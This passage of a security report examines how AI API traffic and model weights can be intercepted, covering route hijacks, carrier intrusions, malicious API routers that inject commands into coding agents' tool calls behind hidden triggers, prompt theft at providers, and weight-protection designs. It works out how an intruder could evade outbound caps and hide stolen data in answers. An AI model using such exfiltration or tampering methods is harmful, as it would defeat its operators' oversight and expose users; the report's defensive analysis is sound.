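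Softaculous complains that Hetzner never alerted it to the hijack and acknowledged the problem only on 31 August. Let's Encrypt has revoked the certificate, but too late to protect servers that had installed the update. Neither Hetzner nor Let's Encrypt appears to have published its own account of the incident. SecurityWeek's *Malicious Virtualizor Update Served via BGP Hijacking* reports that Softaculous has released a tool to scan for the malware and is adding signatures to its updates.

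### KLAYswap and Celer Bridge

The two attacks of 2022 followed a similar pattern. KLAYswap, a South Korean cryptocurrency exchange, loaded a script on its website from servers of the internet company Kakao. The attackers hijacked the route to those servers, obtained a certificate, and served a malicious version of the script to KLAYswap's users. Madory cites the Princeton group's finding that both companies were using TLS properly. The same kind of attack could expose users of an AI service whose web page or coding assistant loads components from other companies.

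Celer Bridge, a service for moving cryptocurrency between blockchains, ran on Amazon's cloud. Amazon's ROAs at the time allowed several origin ASes and any block from a /10 down to a /24, so a forged route to a small block could pass validation. Amazon has since changed its ROAs to match its announcements exactly. Hetzner had a similar weakness four years after the Celer case, even though network engineers knew that case well.

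### The 2026 campaign against Chinese carriers

A different series of hijacks ran from June to October 2026. BGPKIT's *A 2026 BGP Hijack Campaign Against Chinese ISPs* (2026) reconstructs it from public routing archives and finds that the attackers changed their method halfway through.

From 10 June to 7 July, two networks, AS 402425 and AS 198474, announced thirteen /24s inside larger blocks belonging to China Mobile, China Unicom and China Telecom, using their own AS numbers as the origin. This is the simplest kind of hijack, and ROV would have rejected the routes if the carriers had published ROAs for those addresses. None of the thirteen blocks had one, so ROV classified the routes as "not found".

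The announcements came in short bursts on 26 days. The median burst lasted 5.5 minutes, and the longest reported by any single network lasted 138 minutes. Short bursts give defenders little time to react, and someone who takes a snapshot of the routing table every few hours may miss them.

On 19 July the attackers switched to forged-origin routes, placing AS 402425 in the path next to a carrier's real AS number as if it were that carrier's provider. The first six blocks belonged to China Unicom and together contained about 1.44 million addresses, compared with 256 in each block of the earlier phase. On 1 August one snapshot showed 1,294 China Mobile prefixes with a false path. The number then fell to between 76 and 225, and the routes disappeared from the daily snapshots after 14 October.

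ROV can't detect this second method, so publishing ROAs would have helped only against the first. Twelve of the thirteen original blocks now have a ROA that makes the June announcements invalid. This is part of a wider increase in China, where the share of IPv4 addresses in RPKI-valid routes rose from 3.7 percent in September 2025 to 83.0 percent a year later, according to IPinfo's *RPKI Now Protects 70% of Internet Routes*. The attackers may have switched methods because of the new ROAs, but the routing data can't show their reasons.

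China's national computer emergency team, CNCERT, published its findings on 20 October. According to Global Times' *China releases report on multi-province gambling-site redirect attacks*, the attackers altered DNS answers in the diverted traffic, sending users in several provinces to gambling websites. CNCERT traced the changes to AS 402425, which a US company called Qorexa Labs had registered in April. The full text of the findings, in IT之家's *多省份发生用户访问请求异常跳转至博彩网站事件，国家互联网应急中心公布调查情况*, adds that the attackers had entered false information in a routing registry. Carriers that build filters from such registries might then have accepted the false routes as properly registered.

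BGPKIT's data independently supports the routing part of this account. The claim about altered DNS answers rests on CNCERT's own measurements, and CNCERT does not mention false certificates in its report. A false DNS answer alone should make a connection to an AI API fail, because the substitute server has no certificate for the API's domain.

The hijacked addresses belonged to carriers, so the false routes diverted traffic bound for those networks. A similar attack on AI users would divert the API's responses to them. The attacker couldn't decrypt an existing connection, but could record the sizes and timing of streamed tokens and try to infer the topic. Protecting only the API's address block wouldn't prevent this, because the customer's internet provider controls the customer's address block.

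### Hijacks that route validation contained

ROV works much better when the false route fails the check. In March 2022, the Russian provider RTComm announced one of Twitter's /24s for about 45 minutes, apparently while trying to block the site inside Russia. Twitter had published a ROA for those addresses, and the route didn't spread far. Madory counts India's blocking of Telegram in June 2026 as another case in which ROV limited the accidental spread of a route. By contrast, in February 2008, before ROAs existed, Pakistan Telecom tried to block YouTube at home, and its route drew in YouTube's traffic from around the world for about two hours.

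IPinfo's measurements suggest that such containment is now normal. A typical route with a valid record is visible from 596 vantage points, while a typical invalid one is visible from two. Of the routes that are invalid because the wrong network announced the addresses, 71 percent are visible from only one vantage point. Some of these routes would have stayed local without ROV, but the gap is large enough to suggest that ROV contributes.

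Curator, a Russian company that sells protection against network attacks, also reports that 38.2 percent fewer networks carried out hijacks in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to CNews' *Curator зафиксировал аномальный рост числа глобальных BGP-инцидентов* (2026). The company attributes the fall to the spread of ROAs. The count doesn't measure how much damage each hijack does.

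These figures mostly cover mistakes and careless attacks. A careful attacker can read the public ROAs and choose an address block that has no ROA or one whose ROA sets a loose maximum length. As ROV spreads, there will probably be fewer successful hijacks, with a larger share of them deliberate.

### The same attack against AI traffic

Suppose an AI company's servers are in a /24 inside a larger block with a loose ROA, and an attacker repeats the Virtualizor sequence, including the certificate. The consequences would depend on how the two ends set up their connections.

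In this case, TLS does not protect an API client that trusts any public CA. The client connects to the attacker's server, finds a valid certificate for the right domain, and sends its API key and prompt. The attacker can forward the request to the real API through a network that hasn't accepted the false route, then return the answer. Even at the Virtualizor peak, about a quarter of the networks in RIPE's data were not diverted. The customer would see a working service and perhaps a short delay, while the attacker could read every request and answer and change the tool calls in an agent's answers.

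Connections that were already open when the false route appeared would break, since the attacker doesn't have their encryption keys. Most programs would then reconnect to the attacker. An unstable route would cause this repeatedly and might expose more customers than a stable one, though the company could notice the wave of broken connections. If the attacker forwarded requests, the company might also see many customers' API keys arriving from the same few addresses. The stolen API keys would keep working after the hijack until their owners cancelled them.

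A client that pins the server's public key would refuse the connection. The attacker's certificate is valid, but it contains the attacker's key, so the check fails before the client sends its API key or prompt. The attacker still learns the client's address and when it tried to connect. The customer experiences the hijack as an intermittent outage over a day and a half, and there is some risk that staff will turn pinning off to restore service. Some software pins the CA instead of the server's key. If the attacker had deceived that CA, the client would accept the attacker's certificate.

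For the third transfer, suppose the developer is uploading a 1-terabyte weight file to a deployment site, and the attacker has hijacked the site's addresses. The developer's software relies on public CAs, but the developer has signed the file and encrypted it with a key sent separately. At 10 gigabits per second, the upload takes about 13 minutes. A burst of 5.5 minutes, the median in the early phase of the Chinese campaign, would give the attacker about 41 percent of the encrypted file. If the upload software resumes after interruptions, the attacker could get the whole file in three such bursts.

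The second Virtualizor wave would have left far more time. Every snapshot from 01:20 to 03:30 on 30 August shows widespread diversion, and those 130 minutes are almost ten times as long as the upload takes. A hijacker with a single fast server could therefore collect a frontier model's weights if the developer happened to send them during that period. An attacker who knows the delivery schedule could time the hijack to coincide with the transfer.

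The attacker receives ciphertext, and the developer's signature prevents them from passing a substitute model to the site. Virtualizor's customers had no such signature to check. If their update software had checked signatures with a key it already stored, it would have rejected the malicious package regardless of whether the route or the certificate was compromised.

If the developer had relied on TLS alone, the attacker would have received usable weights. Encrypting the file is a very small burden compared with that loss, and the developer can do it without help from carriers, CAs or hosting companies.

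### What public routing data can miss

The victims in these cases were a software company, cryptocurrency services, carriers and popular websites. None was an AI developer, but a hijack of an AI developer's traffic could leave few traces in public data, especially if it was short or affected only one region.

BGPKIT's reconstruction shows how easily an analyst can overlook an attack. A first search, limited to routes originating from the suspicious networks, suggested that the campaign had ended on 7 July. A search for those networks anywhere in the path uncovered almost three more months of activity. Hourly sampling also revealed 14 days of hijacking that snapshots taken every eight hours had missed. BGPKIT describes its counts as minimums.

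Public collections also receive data from only a few hundred networks, many of them large. A false route that reaches one regional carrier may never appear in them. In the stealthy hijacks described earlier, even the affected network has only correct routes in its table.

Routing data also records paths, but not whether the attacker copied prompts, replaced a file or did nothing. Certificate logs can provide some of the missing evidence. In the Virtualizor case, anyone watching the logs for Softaculous's domains could have found the false certificate on the first evening, about 11 hours before Hetzner acted.

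## Recorded interception by carriers, hosting providers and API intermediaries

Carriers, hosting providers and API routers can intercept traffic without announcing a false route, so outsiders have learned of it mostly through leaks, mistakes and planted bait.

### The links between Google's data centers

In October 2013 the Washington Post reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA) and its British counterpart, GCHQ, were copying traffic from the fiber links between Google's data centers and between Yahoo's. The report drew on documents leaked by former NSA contractor Edward Snowden. According to one document, NSA headquarters received about 181 million new records in 30 days, some with only metadata and others with text, audio or video.

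Google already encrypted the connection between a user and its front end. The front end decrypted the data, which then crossed the company's private links in readable form. An NSA sketch marked the front end as the place where encryption was added and removed. Google held all the encryption keys, but the agencies could read the data on the private links without them. The Washington Post reported that they accessed a cable or switch outside the United States through an unnamed telecommunications company.

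Encrypting the internal links would have left the agencies with ciphertext. Google had begun encrypting its links before the report and sped up the work that year. In March 2014 it said it encrypted every Gmail message moving between its data centers, and Yahoo finished encrypting its links the same month.

An AI company can use a private line to copy weights between its own sites or to send prompts from a front end to a distant serving machine. This keeps the traffic off the public internet, but another party usually owns the cable or the building where it surfaces.

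### Salt Typhoon

Salt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a group of hackers whom US officials link to the Chinese government. In November 2024 the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA said that the hackers had broken into several telecommunications companies and stolen customers' call records. The agencies said the hackers had also obtained the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied information that was subject to court-ordered surveillance requests.

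US law requires carriers to be able to tap a customer's line when a court orders it. An intruder who reaches the systems that handle these orders may learn whom the police are watching. In January 2025 the US communications regulator, the FCC, ruled that the same law requires carriers to secure their networks against unlawful access, but it withdrew the ruling that November.

Agencies from 13 countries described the methods in a joint advisory in August 2025. The hackers targeted carriers' large backbone routers and the routers that connect customers. They mostly exploited known flaws for which fixes existed, and the agencies had not seen them exploit any previously unknown ones. Once inside, they changed router settings to keep their access, captured packets, and set up tunnels that could carry copied traffic away. They also collected network administrators' logins in transit. The FBI said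 at the time that the campaign had reached at least 200 American organizations and 80 countries.

Intercepting a carrier's traffic can take little equipment. Canada's cyber agency reported in June 2025 that hackers, probably from the same group, had reconfigured at least one router at a Canadian carrier that February to create a tunnel for collecting traffic.

Carriers can access the content of ordinary calls and text messages because they hold any encryption keys, so the intruders could access it too. End-to-end encryption would have prevented this, and in December 2024 CISA advised people at high risk to use only messaging apps that have it. The official accounts don't describe anyone decrypting TLS connections, so API traffic through a compromised carrier should have stayed confidential, apart from what traffic analysis reveals. But if an employee logs in to an AI account with a code sent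 by text message, an intruder in the carrier's network can read the code.

An intruder in a carrier's router can also redirect traffic. If a company's servers depend on that carrier alone, every certificate authority (CA) has to check the company's domain through the carrier's routers, and the intruder could answer the check without announcing any routes to other networks.

### jabber.ru

Someone appears to have intercepted traffic to jabber.ru, a large Russian messaging service, on the networks of its two hosting providers in Germany, Hetzner and Linode. In October 2023 the service's administrator connected to it and got a warning that its certificate had expired. The certificate on the server was still valid, but a machine on the network path was presenting a different one, which the machine's operator had forgotten to renew.

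The administrator and a researcher known as ValdikSS published their investigation that month. The public logs contained Let's Encrypt certificates that the service had never requested, the earliest from 18 April. On the main port for users' connections, the TLS handshake that arrived at the server was not the one the user's software had sent. Something between the two was therefore ending each TLS connection and opening a new one. They found no sign of a break-in on the servers, though one server had recorded a 19-second loss of its network link in July. Their evidence confirms interception from 21 July to 19 October, and the April certificates suggest it may have started three months earlier.

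The investigators inferred, without a court order or admission to confirm it, that the authorities had made both companies set up a lawful wiretap. They thought it much less likely that someone had broken into both companies' internal networks to target one service. Their inference is plausible because the same arrangement appeared at two unrelated providers.

The interceptor held the private keys for its own certificates, so it could read whatever passed through, including contact lists and stored messages, and could have altered messages. Nobody has shown which conversations it kept. End-to-end encrypted messages stayed private if the users had verified each other's keys.

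Checking the domain from several places did not help, because every check had to reach Hetzner or Linode. An account-bound CAA record with DNSSEC would probably have stopped Let's Encrypt from issuing the certificates. Pinning would have made users' software refuse them, and an alert on the certificate logs could have exposed the first certificate six months earlier.

These defenses are limited when an AI API runs on rented servers, because the hosting provider controls the hardware as well as the network. A provider that can't obtain a new certificate may still be able to copy the existing private key from the server's disk or memory, which leaves nothing in the logs.

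### A false route inside Amazon's cloud

*How some Let's Encrypt renewal failures pointed to an AWS traffic hijacking* (Finnigan, 2024) describes an accidental diversion of traffic. In March 2024, the certificates for a few small websites stopped renewing. Let's Encrypt's main check succeeded, but some of its remote checks, which ran on Amazon's cloud, got no answer. Finnigan found that his server was unreachable from every Amazon region he tried.

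The cause was Direct Connect, an Amazon service that links a customer's network to the cloud. The customer announces its addresses over BGP, and Amazon prefers these routes to any it receives from the internet. Another company had mistyped one number in a test environment, so it announced a block that included the address of Finnigan's server. Amazon's traffic to the server went to that company's network, which dropped it. The company corrected the mistake in mid-May, about two months after the first failed renewals.

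Amazon told Finnigan that it normally accepts such routes only after checking that the customer owns the addresses, and that this check had gone wrong. Amazon has since extended the check. It used RPKI on its connections to the public internet but had not adopted it for Direct Connect, citing the burden on customers.

Nothing suggests that anyone read the traffic, so this was not interception in the strict sense. But the domain checks used plain HTTP, so a deliberate attacker in the same position could have answered them. Every remote check from Amazon might then have passed, leaving only the check from Let's Encrypt's own data center to prevent a false certificate from being issued. A CA that ran all its checks from one cloud would not have had that protection.

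Finnigan also checked public routing data and found nothing unusual, because the false route existed only inside Amazon. Many companies run their AI agents on rented cloud servers, and a similar mistake could divert requests those agents send to an API hosted elsewhere, while the API's operator saw a normal route. TLS would keep the diverted requests from being read, but the agents would lose access to the API.

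### Content delivery networks and inspection proxies

Some intermediaries decrypt traffic because one of the communicating parties has asked them to. A content delivery network (CDN) answers requests for its customers' websites from servers close to the users. It holds a certificate for each customer's domain, so TLS ends at the CDN, and users usually can't tell.

In February 2017 Tavis Ormandy, a researcher at Google, noticed that Cloudflare's servers were adding fragments of their own memory to some web pages. The fragments included passwords, cookies and private messages from other customers' sites, and search engines had stored copies. Cloudflare traced the leak to a bug in software that rewrote pages. During the worst five days, the leak affected about one request in 3.3 million. TLS had worked correctly on every connection, but Cloudflare's shared servers held the decrypted data in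 memory. Cloudflare had encrypted the links between its own machines because of the 2013 revelations, and one leaked fragment contained a key that protected those links.

Some CDNs let site owners keep the certificate's private key to themselves, but this wouldn't have prevented the leak, because the CDN still needs the keys for each session and can read the contents with them.

Corporate inspection proxies decrypt traffic on the client's side, using certificates issued by the employer's own certificate authority, which staff laptops trust. The employer can then read prompts sent to an AI service, often for the legitimate purpose of stopping staff from pasting in secrets. But the laptop can no longer check the real server's certificate, so it has to rely on the proxy to do so.

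*The Security Impact of HTTPS Interception* (Durumeric, Ma and colleagues, 2017) compared TLS handshakes with those that the browser named in each request would normally send, and found interception on 4 to 11 percent of connections, depending on the service. Among connections through network inspection devices, 62 percent were less secure than the browser's own connection would have been. That figure is probably out of date, since those products have had nearly ten years to improve, but the security of an intercepted connection still depends on the proxy's checks.

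### Malicious routers of AI APIs

Some API routers sell access for much less than the provider charges. The test of 428 routers by Liu and colleagues, mentioned in the first section, shows what some of them do with the traffic.

*Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026), a blog post based on the full paper, describes the method. The researchers opened an account at each router and sent a coding agent's work through it, using tasks that normally lead to shell commands and software installations. They ran every command that came back in an isolated environment and watched for unexpected connections and file changes. They also let each router see credentials for Amazon accounts they controlled and the key to a cryptocurrency wallet, as bait.

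| Behavior | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Injected malicious code into a tool call | 1 | 8 |
| Hid the injection behind a trigger | 0 | 2 |
| Planted Amazon credential used afterwards | 0 | 17 |
| Planted wallet emptied | 0 | 1 |

(*Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* reports 18 routers that abused credentials, evidently by adding the wallet to the 17.)

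The counts are minimums because some routers may have had triggers that the researchers never set off. Of the two routers found to have triggers, one behaved normally for the first 50 requests. The other was triggered only when the agent was working on a project written in Rust or Go and running commands without asking for approval. A short test would have missed both. The study also cannot detect a router that copies prompts and does nothing visible with them.

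Identifying who misused the credentials is harder, because API routers often buy access from other routers, and each one in the chain decrypts the traffic. The customer chooses only the first router. A stolen key therefore shows that someone in the chain read the request, but not necessarily the company that sold the customer access.

Two further experiments showed how honest-looking routers become part of this market. Liu and colleagues leaked one of their own OpenAI keys in places where router operators gather. Strangers used it to generate 100 million tokens, and the traffic exposed several users' coding sessions. The group also set up poorly secured routers as decoys. Other people's services sent about 2 billion tokens through them, exposing 99 credentials in 440 coding sessions. In 401 of those sessions, the agent was running commands without asking for approval, so an altered command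 could have run immediately.

### A more reassuring sample

*What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 routers that sell access to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, and found no confirmed cases of injected code in 3,332 responses. This is consistent with Liu and colleagues' finding that 2.1 percent of routers inject code, because at that rate a random sample of 20 has a 65 percent chance of containing none that do. Wu and colleagues' sample was also likely to include fewer malicious routers, because they required public prices and payment by credit card or PayPal. Their simple requests might also not have set off a hidden trigger.

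The researchers also found that four routers returned tool calls when the request had explicitly disabled tools, though none did so when they repeated the test. Five routers reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API did for the same request. The researchers could see the account balance at one of these five, where the customer paid for the extra tokens. The router may have added hidden instructions to the prompt or overcharged, and a customer can't tell which.

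Wu and colleagues also compared the routers' answers to factual questions with those from the official models. Seven of the ten cheap routers gave noticeably different answers for at least one model, compared with two of the ten that charged the official price or more. Substituting a cheaper model could explain the differences, but so could changed settings or stored answers. Several results also changed on retesting.

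### Routers that companies run themselves

A company can avoid third-party API routers by running its own, often with the open-source program LiteLLM. The company then controls the machine where TLS ends, but it also keeps all its provider keys in one place.

Cybernews' *Hackers could steal OpenAI, Anthropic keys through LiteLLM bugs* reports two serious flaws that the security company Check Point found in the LiteLLM router in 2026. One let a user with read-only access take over the router. The other could redirect requests, along with the provider keys, to an attacker's server. LiteLLM fixed both in version 1.83.9. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* describes another flaw with a similar effect. Any logged-in user could exploit it, and LiteLLM fixed it only in August, in later versions. Because such routers are also built into other AI products, some companies may be running one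 without knowing it.

### Prompts stolen behind the router

Even an honest router must pass prompts to a company that runs the model. To test what happens there, Moore's team at the security company Dragos hid unique web links and fake Amazon keys in about two million prompts sent to AI services between July and November 2026 (Moore, 2026, *Three breaches, endless leaks*). According to UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*, each secret went into one request to one provider, so any later use pointed to where it had leaked.

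The team found signs of break-ins at at least three providers. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* reports that in the largest case, thieves took a couple of hundred of the fake keys, tried some within hours and used them for tens of thousands of requests to Amazon. The thieves almost certainly copied real customers' prompts too, because the same systems handled the prompts and the fake keys.

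Some of the stolen prompts came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran. Moore reasonably infers that the thieves were copying data where requests enter the provider's systems. If so, the theft took place just behind the machine that removes the encryption, at much the same point as the smiley face on the NSA's sketch.

Resellers leaked prompts without any break-in. Moore sent identical requests containing bait to the same model through different resellers and tracked which routes led to someone using it. Several resellers could read and keep customers' prompts with ordinary logging tools. Systems at a Chinese AI laboratory also opened the secret links in more than half of the requests for its models, including about two-thirds of those marked for no data collection or zero retention. A visit to a link in a marked request shows that the text went further than the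 setting implied, but it doesn't prove that a person read the prompt, because software may well have opened the link automatically.

OpenRouter, a large router through which many of these providers sell access, removed three of them in November. It also withdrew the "zero data retention" label from 125 model listings until they pass new tests, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). OpenRouter said its own systems had not been breached. It had not named the three providers by 1 December. ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* names them as Together AI, Phala and Novita, which had each published an account of an incident. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* treats that identification as unproven, which seems safer.

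The three companies' accounts, as ENTER.CO summarizes them, describe different failures. At Together AI, a coding agent exposed a credential, and an outsider used it to download stored prompt samples. At Phala, an attacker broke into a server that was processing requests. At Novita, a configuration error sent some requests to the model's original developer, MiniMax, for more than five months. In all three cases, the customer's encrypted connection would have looked normal. Together AI would have prevented its loss by deleting the prompts, while Phala would have needed protection on the server itself.

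### Why the client's TLS check succeeds

The jabber.ru interceptor needed a false certificate because users were trying to connect to jabber.ru. An API router does not need one because the customer has entered the router's own address in the software's settings. The router presents a genuine certificate for that address, and the client correctly verifies that it has reached the router. Pinning or mutual TLS would confirm the router's identity with more certainty, but TLS has no field in which the model provider could vouch for what the router returns.

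Liu and colleagues built their own malicious router and tested it on four coding agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. None checked whether a tool call had been changed in transit, and nearly every altered call arrived in a form the agent accepted. A permission prompt or a sandbox could still have stopped the command from running.

The customer can block suspicious commands without anyone's help. In the researchers' tests, a filter that allowed only downloads from approved sites and installations of approved packages stopped every simple attack and blocked 1 percent of harmless commands. It stopped none of the attacks designed to get around it, such as placing the malicious file on an approved site. The filter is an easy precaution, but I wouldn't call a router safe because of it.

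### Signed responses and encryption past the router

Liu and colleagues propose that model providers sign their responses. The customer's software would send a new random number with each request. The provider would sign that number together with the model's name and the full tool call, and the software would verify the signature before running anything. The check would fail if a router changed even one character of a command or passed off a cheaper model as the one requested. It would also fail if the router reused an old response, because the random number wouldn't match. The researchers knew of no major provider that signed responses this way.

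If the provider's signature covered only the response, a router could add its own instructions to the prompt, and the provider would sign its answer to the altered prompt. Including a hash of the request in the signed data would let the customer detect the change. The customer would also need to get the provider's public key from somewhere other than the router. Many routers translate responses from one provider's format into another's, which breaks the signature unless they also pass along the original response.

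A signature doesn't hide content, so it would not have protected the planted credentials that leaked at the 17 routers. Only encryption that continues past the router to an attested endpoint at the provider can prevent such leaks. The router would still see what it needs for billing, but it could no longer choose a model based on the prompt's content or store answers for reuse.

Xie and colleagues propose a compromise called AEGIS, which requires no change by the provider. The router handles readable text only inside protected hardware, which the customer's software checks before sending a prompt. The router's operator can then manage accounts and forward requests without seeing their contents. In tests, AEGIS blocked all four kinds of attack the researchers tried and added little delay. It still has the weaknesses of protected hardware, which are greatest when the operator owns the machine,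 as a router's operator may.

AEGIS's protection also ends once traffic leaves the router for the provider. The provider receives the prompt in readable form, so AEGIS would not have prevented the thefts that Moore found. Encrypting prompts to an attested endpoint could have protected them from thieves at the point where traffic enters a provider's systems, provided that the model itself ran inside the protected hardware.

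## Security designs and official guidance for moving and serving weights

Someone who breaks into a deployment site still has to get about a terabyte of weights out of it. The strictest security designs cut or narrow the site's connections so that intruders can't get the weights out even if they control some of the machines. These designs rest on engineering arguments and expert judgment. Some of their components are in daily use, but none of the documents discussed here reports a test of a complete site.

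### RAND's requirements of 2024

RAND based its five security levels mainly on interviews with 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. Most of the experts commented on only a minority of the possible attacks, and they disagreed significantly on some points. RAND roughly averaged their estimates. The levels are therefore informed opinion about what would stop an attacker.

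RAND observes that most work with a model doesn't require free access to the weights. From SL3 upward, RAND calls for interfaces that resist copying. For example, a serving program can accept a prompt and return an answer without having any command that returns the weights. Against the most capable states, RAND also calls for completely isolated networks and physical limits on the bandwidth between the weights and the outside world.

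RAND acknowledged that companies usually sell access to their models through an online API that must always be available, which limits how far they can isolate the models.

### What a data diode guarantees

A data diode is a link whose hardware can carry data in only one direction. A common design has a light source at one end of an optical fiber and a light sensor at the other, with nothing that could send light back. Even an attacker who controls the computers at both ends can't send data the wrong way through it.

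The benefit depends on which way the diode points. If it points into the site, weights and updates can enter but nothing can leave through it. If it points outward, the site can send out answers or security logs, but nobody can send commands in through it.

A diode doesn't check what it carries. Srinivasan and Vasu (2026), in *Broadcast Zero-Trust Edge Computing*, describe an AI terminal that only receives data, and list attacks that could still reach it. A malformed file might exploit a bug in the software that reads it, or a false update might replace the model. Their answer is to verify a signature before any other software touches the data, which makes whoever holds the signing key a trusted party. They also prove that a remote attacker can't reach the terminal over a network, but this follows almost directly from their assumption that it has no network connection. (They have filed a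 provisional patent application on the design.)

TLS can't run through a single diode because its handshake needs messages in both directions, so only the developer's own encryption and signature protect a weight file that enters this way. The receiver also can't request lost data, so the sender has to repeat the file or add error-correction data. The site can't send out the attestation report that the key service described earlier needs before it releases the file key, so someone has to bring the key by another route.

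Srinivasan and Vasu's terminal runs the model itself and gives its output optically to someone physically present. A service with remote customers needs an outbound path. Its designers can add a second diode that points outward, but the two diodes together form a two-way connection, so an intruder who gets in through a malicious prompt could try to send the weights out among the answers. Separate links do let the designers apply different checks in each direction and limit outbound traffic.

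### RAND's secure inference data centers

RAND's design of August 2026 combines diodes with strict partitions inside the site. Data passes between partitions through formally verified protocols, which are protocols mathematically proven to have certain properties. A proof might show that the partition holding the weights can send out only messages formatted as answers. Like the proofs for TLS, such a proof depends on its assumptions, and a correctly formatted answer can still contain stolen data.

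A site built on these principles could handle a request roughly as follows. This is an illustration of the principles and not RAND's specification.

1. The customer connects over TLS to an outer partition, which checks the API key and the size and format of the prompt.
2. The prompt goes through an inbound diode to the partition that runs the model.
3. The answer goes through an outbound diode to a third partition, which checks its format and enforces a limit on volume.
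4. The outer partition sends the answer to the customer.

The weights would enter separately, on a drive or through an inbound diode, and the site would verify the developer's signature before loading them. Customers would reach the outer partition over the ordinary internet, so a route hijacker with a false certificate could still impersonate it and read prompts, but this would not help the hijacker reach the weights.

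RAND emphasizes giving the site only the features its purpose requires, from the first concept down to the circuits. Comer, who works at RAND, and Young describe a similar exercise in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (2026). They started from the losses a site must prevent, listed the steps it has to perform, and removed as many steps as they could. The resulting design has custom equipment, fixed software, no networking, restricted physical inputs and very few people on site. They also accepted a service that tolerates delays and runs intermittently. They see "limited upside" in adding controls to a general-purpose data center.

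Because of these limits, RAND doesn't recommend its sites for general use. The software is fixed, so the operator can't quickly add a feature or a faster serving program, and limited connectivity rules out agents that browse the web. RAND regards the individual technologies as proven but still asks for detailed design work and prototypes, because the combination hasn't been proven.

### Limits on outbound data

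A cap on outbound bandwidth slows the theft of weights even if nobody notices the intruder. If the site can send only 1 megabit (10⁶ bits) per second, the 8 × 10¹² bits of a 1-terabyte model take 8 × 10⁶ seconds to send, or about 93 days.

The protection depends on what the attacker can do about the file size and the number of exits.

| Situation | Time to take the model |
|---|---|
| The attacker uses the whole cap | 93 days |
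| The attacker uses a tenth of it to avoid notice | 926 days |
| The attacker first compresses the model sixteenfold | 5.8 days |
| The attacker takes a different twelfth from each of 12 sites | 7.7 days |
| Compression and 12 sites together | About 12 hours |

The sixteenfold figure comes from Brown and colleagues' experiment on a small model, and frontier models may not compress as well. The last row also applies only if the attacker breaks into every site. Even so, a developer that sets the cap by dividing the file size by an acceptable number of days will overestimate its protection.

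The same cap also limits the service. One megabit per second is 125,000 bytes per second, or 31,250 tokens per second at about 4 bytes of text per token. That is enough for 625 simultaneous answers at 50 tokens per second each. If the site sends every token separately with 120 bytes of formatting and encryption, as in the earlier streaming example, capacity falls to about 1,000 tokens per second, or 20 simultaneous answers. The operator can avoid most of this overhead by placing the cap between the model and the front end and adding the formatting after the cap.

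Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, make a cap on outgoing data the last line of defense. Their draft, from the industry task force on SL5, puts the weights in "weight enclaves", small isolated networks where only approved and signed code may run. Hardware at the edge of each enclave enforces the cap, so it holds even if an attacker takes over the software. They suggest removing the model's intermediate reasoning before an answer leaves, or sending summaries instead of full results.

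In the draft, Thiergart and colleagues list the right threshold as an open question and say that organizations should base it on the model's size and the expected attacker. Their main assumption is that the model is much larger than the output the enclave has to send. If it isn't, the organization needs another control.

Anthropic already uses a form of this defense in a commercial service. In May 2025, when it introduced stricter security for Claude Opus 4, it said it had set preliminary limits on outbound bandwidth from the environments that hold its weights. Its systems can block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft. The company expected to lower the limits over time until it would be very difficult to steal the weights before anyone noticed. It gave no figures, so outsiders can't calculate how long a theft would take. The early version also appears to have relied partly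 on detection, which is weaker than a cap that works without it.

A cap limits how much data leaves, but an intruder can still hide stolen data in permitted traffic, for example in small variations in the wording or format of answers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) presents a schematic design and feasibility assessment for a gateway device that captures traffic for later verification and removes variations in outgoing data that could hide a message. The device could complement a cap by reducing the share of the permitted volume that an intruder can use.

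### Carrying weights on physical media

Under the SL5 draft, each enclave must fit in one building and may not have a direct network link to another enclave. Any transfer above the outbound limit must go on encrypted physical media. A new model therefore reaches a second site on a drive, which also lets the site distributing the weights keep its own outbound limit low.

The rest of the SL5 network may span several cities, and the draft requires two encryption devices from different suppliers, one after the other, on every link between facilities, so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose the traffic. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether long-distance links can withstand the most capable states, even with several encryptors. Nobody is expected to break a 256-bit cipher, so the more plausible worry is about the devices that hold the keys, and about an intruder misusing a fast outbound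 connection next to the weights.

| | Network transfer | Encrypted drive with a courier |
|---|---|---|
| Time for 1 terabyte | 80 seconds at 100 gigabits per second | Hours or days |
| Who could copy it | Carriers, route hijackers and anyone who taps the line | Anyone who handles the drive |
| Signs of copying | Often none | A missing drive is obvious, but a careful copy may not be |
| Danger to the receiving site | Flaws in software that accepts connections | Malicious files, or a drive with altered electronics |
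| Urgent correction | Minutes | The next delivery |

A courier who delivers a one-terabyte drive in six hours moves data at an average of about 370 megabits per second, and carrying a second drive doubles the rate. The delay matters more for updates. If the developer discovers a dangerous flaw in the model, a site without a network connection must either keep running the old version or stop until a new drive arrives. Someone must also bring the site notice when the developer revokes a signing key.

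When weights are delivered on a physical drive, custody depends on the people who handle it. The SL5 draft requires two people to authorize operations on weights, and at least one of them must have passed the strictest level of vetting. If the developer encrypts the file and sends the key separately, someone who steals the drive gets only unusable ciphertext, as would someone who intercepted a network transfer. Theft of a drive is also less likely to go unnoticed than interception on a fiber link, provided that someone checks the seals.

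Drives can also carry an attack into a site. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, spread on USB drives and reached equipment at an Iranian nuclear plant that had no internet connection. A site can reduce this danger by reading drives on a dedicated machine, verifying the signature there, and passing the file on through a diode.

Governments have begun to run commercial models at their own sites. In January 2025, OpenAI announced an agreement to deploy one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. The announcement did not explain how the weights would reach the laboratory.

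### Official guidance and draft standards

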